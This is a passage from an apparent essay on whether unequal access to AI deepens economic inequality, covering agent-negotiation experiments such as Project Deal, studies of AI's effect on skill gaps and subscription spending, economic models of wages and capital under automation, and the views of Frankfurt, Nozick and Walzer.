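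The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
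| Price received as a seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was 12 dollars and the mean about 20, so either price difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price. Some individual gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38.

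The price differences are a pure transfer, since every dollar an Opus seller gained came from the buyer. The extra deals may have created value, because a sale normally leaves both people better off. But stronger agents may also have made some sales that weaker agents would otherwise have made, by reaching the buyer first.

People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Customers who can't tell that an agent is costing them money have no reason to replace it, so competition would do little to correct the problem. But people who overlook a loss of two or three dollars on a second-hand item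 might still notice a proportionate loss on a car.

The volunteers were Anthropic employees who traded with colleagues and had little at stake. The price estimates are based on completed deals, which weren't a random sample, and Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its more capable model is worth having, though it also published the statistically insignificant results.

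### Other experiments with unequal agents

An earlier simulation found a similar pattern. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, played both roles, weaker sellers received 9.5 per cent less on average and up to 14 per cent less, while weaker buyers paid about 2 per cent more. The sellers' figures measure the fall in the sale price, although the paper describes it as lost profit. With costs unchanged, profit would have fallen by a larger percentage.

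Part of the gap came from blunders. One small model went over its buyer's budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases. Some buyers' agents revealed how much they could spend and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. The weakest models in this experiment, such as GPT-3.5, were already old in 2025, and such blunders should become rarer as cheap models improve.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer knew more than the seller about demand for the product, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A buyer who can afford a middling model therefore avoids nearly all of these mistakes, and a firm with a weak one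 could catch many of them with a simple automatic check that a contract makes a profit.

The division of gains between buyer and seller depended less consistently on the strength of the model. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini and left the seller unchanged, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Between models from different companies, the stronger one had no reliable advantage. The best model in Alibaba's Qwen family kept 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's Gemini kept 48 per cent. The instructions about how patient each agent should be had the largest influence, and a user can change them at no cost.

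Strong models also increased the total gain. Ignoring the cost of its longer negotiations, the strongest group captured 98.9 per cent of the gains available from trade, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest. So even bargaining is only partly a contest, and two people who both upgrade their agents may both gain.

Current models also seem to make poor use of some of the information they have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood it but didn't reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result. Something similar may explain one of the larger gaps in Project Deal, where an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 and got $35. If most of the advantage comes from a good opening offer, a cheap model could probably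 learn to make one.

Training a model for a specific task can give a buyer a greater advantage than using a larger model. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model trained to bargain won more than twice as much of the gains as much larger models, including GPT-5.4. The most expensive general model is thus not always the strongest opponent. Small buyers are less able to benefit from this, because a large retailer can pay engineers to train a bargaining model on its own sales and a shopper can't.

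The results an agent gets may also depend on who instructs it. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that negotiated for them, and compared the results with negotiations between humans. The results varied more, if anything, when agents bargained. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests that it may be a new source of inequality. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices, but the test covered one kind of instruction and fairly small sums.

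These experiments compare a weak agent with a strong one, but many people today bargain with companies without any agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that poorly equipped agents tend to lose, but leaves open whether this is worse than existing inequalities. Online platforms already have great power over their users, and even a weak agent might reduce it.

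### Who gains when everyone has the same AI

Many trials of AI at work found that it helped weaker workers most, which is some of the strongest evidence against the third premise. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a realistic office task. Participants read an email from their boss, examined several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

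Without AI, people with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. With AI, the gap shrank by about three quarters, to 0.139, because both groups improved but the less educated improved more. When everyone then answered follow-up questions without the assistant, those who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't, but a sizable education gap returned.

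Cruces and colleagues also review earlier studies with similar results. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Novice and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced barely improved. Among 758 management consultants, those who initially performed in the lower half improved by about 43 per cent on tasks that suited AI, compared with 17 per cent for the upper half.

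Other studies found the reverse. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, giving some of them a business adviser based on GPT-4. The published version reports no statistically significant effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which advice they followed.

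A study of more than 160,000 software developers, also covered in the review by Cruces and colleagues, found that experienced developers got most of the gains. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at getting useful answers from the model and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse.

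The type of task explains much of the disagreement. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, concludes that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. A support agent or an office worker answering an email can use much of what the model writes, but someone running a shop has to decide which of its sensible suggestions suits the shop. The Argentine and Kenyan results fit this account well, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

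The pattern may change as AI improves. A model that could judge which advice suits a particular shop might help the struggling entrepreneurs most, but better AI might also let firms do without the worker. Sharp and colleagues point out that the levelling effect comes from people using AI as a tool, and may not last if agents run whole processes with little human input.

Even where AI levels skills, this is weaker evidence against the third premise than it seems, because everyone with access in the Argentina and Kenya experiments had the same assistant. The results show how AI affects differences in skill or education when access is equal, but not when one person can afford a better assistant than another. If AI makes a poorly educated worker nearly as good as a well educated one, a contest between them depends less on education and more on what each can spend on AI.

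### Who pays for better AI

Few households pay for AI. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3 per cent of the bank's customer households did so in early 2026, with a median payment of 20 dollars a month. About 7 per cent of those paying spent more than 100 dollars. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports, based on data from another bank, PNC, that about 2 per cent of American households pay for AI and that many of these households have high incomes.

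Richer people are more likely to pay for AI. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* uses American card payments and reports that about 5 per cent of cardholders with incomes above 150,000 dollars paid for AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with between 2.4 and 3.7 per cent in the lower income groups. The gap between the top and bottom groups had grown from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in a year. But the share paying had roughly doubled in every group, so the richest remained about twice as likely to pay as the poorest.

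The choice of service also varies with income. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026, 80 per cent of Claude's weekly users lived in households with incomes of at least 100,000 dollars, compared with 60 per cent of ChatGPT's users, 37 per cent of Meta AI's and half of all American adults. The survey counted free as well as paid use, and only 201 respondents used Claude. The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* adds that Claude reached only 6 per cent of high earners and that 44 per cent of high earners used no AI. Many people who could easily pay 20 dollars a month evidently don't think it worthwhile, which suggests that a subscription does not yet give its owner a large advantage.

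Heavy users run into limits on how much they can use AI. O'Malley pays 20 dollars a month for ChatGPT and regularly runs out of usage, sometimes for days. The next plan offers five times as much for 100 dollars, which he could afford only by giving up other things. He describes himself as comfortably middle-class and worries about what such limits would mean for poorer people if AI became as necessary as a smartphone.

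Figures on household spending on AI leave out what people get through their jobs. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 Americans who had used AI for work, a third used a service that their employer paid for or provided, half used their own subscription or a free version, and 11 per cent used both kinds. People who lose their jobs may therefore also lose their best AI. However, price doesn't seem to be stopping new businesses from adopting AI. JPMorganChase Institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI* found that 10 per cent of small businesses founded in 2025 had adopted AI within six months, a level that those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach.

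The widest differences in spending are between households and large firms. A 20-dollar monthly subscription costs 240 dollars a year, while Anthropic's largest customers each spend at least 10 million, more than 40,000 times as much. But the advantage in a dispute depends on how much each side spends on that dispute. An insurer that spends 10 million dollars on a million claims averages 10 dollars per claim, which a policyholder with a 20-dollar subscription could match. However, the insurer can spend almost nothing on most claims and thousands of dollars on the few that could cost it most, and it can use what it learns from one claim in all the others.

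## Wages and wealth when machines can replace labour

The fourth premise is that ordinary people's labour loses value as machine intelligence spreads. This goes against the experience of the past two centuries, in which wages have risen while machines became more common.

### Why more capital has usually raised wages

In economics, capital means everything productive other than labour, such as a barber's chair, a factory's machines or a data centre. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel use hammers to explain how accumulating capital usually affects wages and returns. A person has only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two did. As the number of hammers grows, each one earns less for its owner, and hands become more valuable. Accumulating capital therefore usually lowers owners' rate of return and raises wages.

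This works only as long as the hammers need hands. Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, accumulating capital lowers the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners of assets. If it is above 1, accumulating capital raises that share. A standard formula shows how much difference this makes:

Y = (0.3K^ρ + 0.7L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

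Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. ρ is −1 when σ is 0.5, and 0.5 when σ is 2. In the table, labour stays at 1 while capital grows. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output.

| Elasticity | Capital | Output | Wage | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.37 | 1.31 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.4% |
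| 2 | 10 | 2.72 | 1.15 | 58% |
| 2 | 100 | 13.69 | 2.59 | 81% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much capital raises output by only 37 per cent. Workers get more than the whole increase, and the owners' total income falls from 0.30 to 0.06. With an elasticity of 2, the owners take most of the gains and labour's share of income falls, but the wage still rises. Once capital has grown a hundredfold, the wage is higher than it would be with an elasticity of 0.5.

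The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital has long been easy to substitute for labour, so inequality tends to grow until a war or other shock interrupts it. Most economists disagree with him about the past, as do Trammell and Patel, who cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. It found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to push the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour, above 1. Piketty's account of inequality would then be right about the future.

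### When wages fall as well

In the formula above, more capital never lowers the wage. Wages fall only if the technology changes so that machines take over tasks that used to require people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this by dividing all work into very small tasks ranked by complexity. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

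Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into a shrinking set of tasks. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep workers scarce.

Korinek and Suh's simulations, for example, start with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks and a wage of 1.40 in the model's units. If machines became able to do 82 per cent of tasks and capital stayed the same, the wage would drop to 0.50. People would still be needed for the other 18 per cent, but so many would be doing those tasks that an extra worker would add no more than an extra machine. If capital also doubled, the wage would instead be 1.44, slightly higher than at the start. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 0.50 however much capital there is.

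Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages keep growing at roughly today's pace. In the second, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while economic growth reaches 18 per cent a year. In the third, full automation takes only five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the last, AI quickly automates a large number of tasks, but many difficult ones remain. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

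The simulations illustrate a mechanism rather than predict dates, and they treat all workers as alike. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ among workers, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most people's work loses value.

The results also change if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If 10 per cent of income goes to the owners of such a resource, wages peak after about 10 years even when automation is gradual, and after 25 years labour has permanently lost its scarcity. Automating scientific research has the opposite effect, because faster technological progress raises everyone's income, including wages.

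### Why wages might stop growing without disappearing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if computers can do all work, given enough compute. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. In his model, as in Bostrom's multipolar world, a worker cannot earn more than it would cost to have machines do the same job. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy keeps expanding with the supply of compute, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

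His figures suggest how far it could fall. If a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, eight billion brains perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28, far more than the 10^21 he gives for all of today's computers. But he also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54, which would make human work negligible by comparison.

Even so, Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. In his proof, he imagines that a small but representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI, where they produce what people produced before and earn the old wages. If they could produce more in the zone than outside it, an efficient economy would already have moved them there, so they must be earning at least as much outside.

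The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But farmers in the zone would also need land, and owners of data centres or solar farms might outbid them for it. Restrepo accepts that the argument does not hold in such cases, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

The comparison also offers limited reassurance, because the earlier economy in Restrepo's proof has no computers. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, the wage of 0.50 after full automation is what people would earn without machines. Today's workers earn much more than that because the machines they use cannot produce without them. Wages could therefore fall far below their present level without contradicting Restrepo's result.

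Even if total wages rose, some workers would suffer large losses. In Restrepo's model, workers with a particular skill can move to other tasks as machines take over their old ones, until none are left. If a shortage of compute had kept machines from doing their last task, their wages adjust gradually, but if the algorithm was missing, their wages drop suddenly when someone finds it.

### What a machine worker would cost

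Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, argues that people reach opposite conclusions about wages because they start from two different economic principles, both well supported by evidence. One is that the number of jobs isn't fixed. When the population grows, people find new productive things to do, and labour keeps its value. By this reasoning, if AGI could do whatever an ambitious entrepreneur can, labour should also keep its value when AI workers are added, and humans would keep a well-paid niche beside them.

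The other principle is that manufactured goods tend to get cheaper as companies make more of them. AGI would run on chips, electricity and robots, so its price should fall. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guesses that human-level AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour to run. People who had to match that price could not earn enough to buy food.

If both principles hold, factories keep producing AI workers and those workers keep finding profitable work, so the economy grows by far more than 100 per cent a year. That contradicts a third principle, that economies don't grow anywhere near that fast. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because at least one of the three principles must be false.

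The trilemma helps explain why the two economic models disagree. In Restrepo's, there is always equally valuable work for additional compute to do, which supports the price of an AI worker and, with it, human wages. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, growth eventually stops and the wage falls to the yearly cost of owning a machine that could do the same work. Whether people could live on their wages after full automation may therefore depend on land and energy as much as on AI. Trammell and Patel put natural resource owners' share of world income at about 5 per cent, with few signs of a rise, so scarce resources might not limit growth for a long time.

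### Work that people want other people to do

Some economists expect human work to survive even if machines are better at everything. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, points out that machines would not necessarily take over every task they can do better. This is the principle of comparative advantage. A machine designing power stations cannot wait at tables at the same time, so it may make sense for people to do the waiting.

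Restrepo thinks this applies only to work that the economy can do without. Energy, food and defence have to expand as the economy grows, and a fixed number of people could not keep up, so AI would do most of this work. People might keep working in hospitality, live performance and crafts, but this would be because wages there were too low to make automation worthwhile.

Customers who insist on a human could make a bigger difference. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even if full automation were possible. People would then spend a growing share of their money on human services, whose supply machines couldn't increase, much as in the table's rows for an elasticity of 0.5.

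The number of such jobs is hard to predict. Restrepo doubts that parents would refuse a sick child a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. But a reader of Byrnes's post observes that people still watch other people play chess, though computers have been unbeatable for years.

In the comments, Byrnes argues that if people can sell services only to one another but must buy everything else from AI companies, their money gradually runs out. The arrangement can last only if some customers own capital or receive income from someone who does. A preference for human waiters and musicians could therefore spread the income from capital more widely, but could not replace it.

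### Who would own the machines

Ownership is already very unequal, as Trammell and Patel show with American figures. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If wages disappeared and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

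They expect the result to be worse than that, because people own different kinds of capital. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Company shares would gain much more value than houses. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Even if ownership were equal within each wealth group, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would be 0.90, so the true figure is higher.

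Inequality could keep growing after full automation, because rich people save a larger part of their income and tend to earn higher returns. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows at 9 per cent a year and the other at 6, the first will be about four times as large as the second after 50 years and more than sixteen times as large after a century. Falling returns and rising wages work against this process while capital needs labour, but they would no longer do so once labour was fully automated.

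Part of the difference in returns between large and small investors comes from the cost of good advice. Buying $1,000 of investment research from AI each year would use up a tenth of a $10,000 portfolio but a negligible part of a $10 billion one. The sale of machine intelligence could therefore widen the gap in wealth, unless small investors pool their money and share the cost. Trammell and Patel accept that AI might make this easier.

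Small investors also can't buy into most private companies, including many fast-growing start-ups. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel attribute the increase mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can afford to examine a company's secret technology before buying, but members of the public have to guess what it is worth and so will pay less for the company's shares.

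Today, people without wealth can catch up over a lifetime by saving from their wages, and founders of new companies build fortunes that compete with inherited ones. If AI did all the work, including founding companies, neither would be possible, and a family that squandered its money could never earn it back. Poor countries would lose much of their chance to catch up with rich ones for the same reason.

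### Would share listings widen ownership?

Trammell and Patel illustrate how closed the AI industry is by remarking that the sultan of Oman can buy a stake in xAI but an American saving for retirement can't. Anthropic's planned listing weakens this point, because anyone with a brokerage account will be able to buy shares in a leading AI company, and many people will own some through pension and index funds without choosing to. Savers can already own an indirect stake in Anthropic through its investors Amazon and Google.

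But much of the growth came before the listing. Holders of Anthropic's convertible notes gained 72.4 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, and the public had no direct way to share in that gain. The listing does nothing for people who have no savings to invest. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares.

Trammell and Patel expect companies to have less and less reason to go public, because if a few people own nearly all the money, everyone else has little to invest. Anthropic currently plans to go public, however, probably because AI companies need enormous sums for computing power. A single listing, even a very large one, doesn't show that the long shift towards private ownership has ended.

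### Whether labour's share would really fall to zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but argues that it need not reach 100 per cent. People save only if the return covers their equipment's loss in value and pays them for waiting. If the return falls below that level, they stop accumulating capital, and labour keeps a share of income.

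In the production formula, if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, the return on an extra unit of capital falls from 30 per cent to 16 per cent when capital grows tenfold and to 11 per cent when it grows a hundredfold, but never below 9 per cent. If savers require a return of 8 per cent, they keep accumulating capital indefinitely and the labour share shrinks towards zero. If they require 12 per cent, they stop when capital has grown 49-fold, and the capital share settles at 75 per cent.

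Albrecht, an economist, thinks AI could make savers demand a much higher return on capital, because rapid progress makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want another 3 per cent for waiting, capital has to earn 33 per cent a year for savers to keep investing, no matter how much capital already exists. A shortage of land or energy could also stop accumulation.

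Old chips lose value largely because new ones do more for the same money, which weakens the point about obsolescence. An investor who writes off last year's chips can replace them with more computing power than before. Spending on equipment may therefore stop growing while the work the equipment can do continues to increase.

Albrecht is right that labour could keep a share of income for a long time, perhaps permanently. But if capital received 75 per cent of income and people owned it as unequally as they do now, the result would still be extreme inequality. Albrecht rejects the global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose because he expects it to lower wages.

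### Whether property rights would last

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds the assumptions implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will keep owning most capital, that humans will be able to make sensible decisions about it when AI is far more intelligent than they are, and that the law will protect private property on any scale, up to whole galaxies. Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly everything.

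This is a strong objection to predictions about who will own the galaxies. It matters less over the next few decades, since a difference of three percentage points in returns can make one of two equal fortunes four times as large as the other in 50 years. It also doesn't improve the outlook for people who live on wages. If AI systems took over the world's capital, most people would have lost both their wages and any prospect of income from property.

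Governments could also override property rights to redistribute wealth. Mowshowitz expects voters to tax or confiscate extreme fortunes if they still control the government. The models of wages and capital do not cover the political question of whether voters would keep that control once the state no longer needed their work.

### The labour market in 2026

Full automation has not occurred, but the labour share has been falling in the United States. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), defines the labour share as workers' total compensation divided by the value of output. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a share of 53.0 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent and hourly pay by 1.0 per cent after inflation. The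 production formula allows wages to rise while the labour share falls.

Small changes between quarters mean little, because the bureau revises its figures. Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* later reported 54.1 per cent as a new record low, because the bureau had revised the earlier figure upwards. The longer trend is clearer, with an average of about 55.6 per cent for the current decade according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), which relays another report by Fortune.

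AI is only one possible cause of the fall in US workers' share of GDP. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) notes that the share has been falling for decades, partly because trade unions have weakened and companies have moved factories abroad. Automation has probably contributed, but the overall share doesn't show how much of the recent decline is due to AI.

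The employment figures are also hard to interpret. UA.News reports that American employers created 2 million jobs in 2024, 584,000 in 2025 and only 29,000 in September 2026. Some of the slowdown may reflect a shortage of workers. By one estimate, the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025 as immigration policy has tightened. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in September.

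If machines were replacing people on a large scale, one would expect more layoffs or less hiring. In September, employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, both little changed from August, according to The Tribune. The number who quit rose to 3.4 million, and workers rarely quit in large numbers when they expect trouble finding another job. These totals could still hide losses in particular occupations or among young people looking for their first job.

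Forecasts for the next few years also fall far short of full automation. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited by UA.News, estimate that AI could raise productivity by 15 per cent and displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs while firms adopt it, though they also expect it to create new jobs.

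## Whether inequality matters if everyone becomes richer

Cheap machine intelligence could make the poorest people far better off even if the owners of capital took most of the gains. Suppose the richest households start with 100 times the income of the poorest. If the poorest could one day buy ten times as much as they can now, including excellent medical advice, legal help and tutoring, and the richest could buy a thousand times as much, the richest would then have 10,000 times the income of the poorest. Because everyone would be richer, it isn't obvious that anyone would have reason to complain.

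### Having enough

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *On Inequality* (2015) that economic inequality is not wrong in itself, and that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. If everyone did, he wrote, it would be "of no special or deliberate concern" that some had more. He called this the doctrine of sufficiency. In an earlier article, *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), he imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. If the medicine were divided equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

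Frankfurt thought a person has enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content with what they have, which takes more than the means to survive. He also thought people who keep comparing their income with others' lose sight of what they need themselves. He would ask whether ten times their present income is enough for the households above, and for most of them it probably would be.

But Frankfurt accepted that large fortunes can do harm indirectly, for example when their owners gain improper influence over elections or regulators. This exception matters a lot here, because the third premise is that buyers can turn machine intelligence into wealth and influence.

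In a contest, what counts as enough also depends on what the other side has. A tenant's legal model may be good enough until her landlord buys a better one. *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, a defence of Frankfurt's approach, argues that inequalities that seem important are really cases of someone having too little. The tenant's complaint would be that she lacks adequate legal protection, not that her landlord has more. This saves the doctrine, but the amount she needs rises every time the landlord spends more, so in practice she may need something close to equality.

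### How the fortunes arose

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a distribution is just, however unequal, if people acquired what they own justly or received it from someone who gave or sold it willingly. In his best-known example, everyone starts with a fair share, and a million fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with 250,000 dollars. To restore the original shares, the state would have to keep forbidding or reversing payments that people want to make. An AI company with willing customers could defend its profits in the same way, without having to show that the poor had become richer.

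Nozick set one limit, which he adapted from John Locke. People may not make something their private property if this leaves others worse off than if everyone were still free to use it. So nobody may take all the water in a desert or, as the blog Natural Rights Libertarian explains, acquire it all through a series of purchases. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug and sells it only on his own terms does no wrong, because other people can still get the ingredients.

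A company that trains a model resembles Nozick's researcher as long as others can still get chips and electricity. If it bought so much of either that nobody else could build a model, it would be more like his owner of the water. Even then, Nozick might not object, because he compared people's situation with what it would be in a very poor world without private property, and he expected his limit on ownership to be violated only in something like a catastrophe. He also didn't count losses from competition, so a translator who lost her customers to a machine would have no claim.

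Nozick's defence depends on property having been justly acquired and transferred, which is hard to establish. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) objects that Nozick mentions the need to correct past injustices and then writes as if existing owners had got their property justly. Writers and artists have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission. If they are right, the companies would owe them compensation by Nozick's principles, though this would do little for people whose work the companies never used.

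### Thompson's reply to Trammell and Patel

In January 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson made a less philosophical case in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, responding to Trammell and Patel's warning that those who are richest when AI replaces labour, or their heirs, will eventually own nearly everything. He asks whether it matters who owns the robots if robots satisfy every material desire. Like Mowshowitz, he also doubts that humans would still control AI this capable, or that today's property law would still govern it.

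His historical argument is about farming, which occupied 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later. Food became much cheaper, and people moved into jobs that nobody had imagined, including Thompson's own work as a podcaster. He expects this to continue because people want things from other people, such as art, conversation and love. He also hopes for a revival of beautiful buildings, since medieval builders could spend thousands of person-years on a cathedral when labour was cheap. But labour that cheap would mean the fourth premise had come true.

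Thompson suspects that Trammell and Patel are really worried about envy. As a child in small-town Wisconsin, he felt some status because he had flown by about age ten, when many of his friends never had. Now anyone on Instagram can compare their life with those of people on private jets. He argues that economists who expect envy to survive abundance should also expect people to keep wanting human company, and paid human work to continue as a result. In his summary for Stratechery, he adds that trying to engineer around human nature in advance "guarantees a bad outcome".

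Thompson is right that predictions about human nature should include its better side. But robots that could supply everyone might not do so, because their owners would have to sell to people with little money or choose to give things away. He also makes the objection to inequality too easy to answer by reducing it to envy. Several of the best-known critics of inequality and of markets object to what rich people can do to others, and their arguments would apply even if nobody envied anyone.

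### When money buys everything else

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer accepted that some people could have much more money than others, but objected when money also bought them public office, favourable verdicts or better schooling. He called a good dominant if people who have it can use it to obtain many other goods. According to the encyclopedia entry *Complex Equality (Walzer)*, his rule is that nobody should receive one good merely because they have another, without regard to what the first good means to people.

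Walzer worried less about monopoly. *Spheres of Justice 3* (2019), a reader's notes on his book, quotes him as saying that "Monopoly is not inappropriate within the spheres." Persuasive politicians, for example, may keep winning power, but they mustn't use it to get other goods. Every society also blocks some exchanges. The same reader's *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019) lists human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice and exemptions from jury duty among the things that money typically can't buy.

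Machine intelligence is useful in almost every part of life, so it could make money more dominant. The same model can help its user win a lawsuit, get a child into university and persuade a planning committee without bribing anyone. According to a review of Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books, wealth similarly influences politics mainly by buying television time, which is legal, rather than votes.

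Governments could regulate particular uses, for example by limiting what each side may spend on AI in a lawsuit. Walzer gives them little help in choosing which uses to regulate, because he thinks the rule for distributing a good depends on what the good means to a society, and people have no settled view of what machine intelligence means. An AI that diagnoses illness could count as medical care or as ordinary software. An article in The New York Review of Books questions whether people agree even about medicine, since those who think everyone should get some medical care still disagree about elective surgery and heart transplants.

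In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argues that Walzer is wrong to classify goods mainly by whether money may buy them. Machine intelligence is a good example of his point, because the tokens that help one customer learn Spanish could help another swamp a regulator with objections.

If unequal money causes the trouble, a government could try to make money equal. Walzer rejected this because he thought it would lead to state tyranny. Arneson (2016), in *On complex equality*, compares this worry to Nozick's Chamberlain argument. He also points out that equal purchasing power doesn't require everything to be for sale. A society could give people equal incomes and still ban the sale of votes and verdicts. Equal incomes would remove most of the advantage of rich AI buyers without anyone having to judge what each token was for, but only if the government could keep incomes equal without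 the tyranny Walzer feared.

### When some people must obey others

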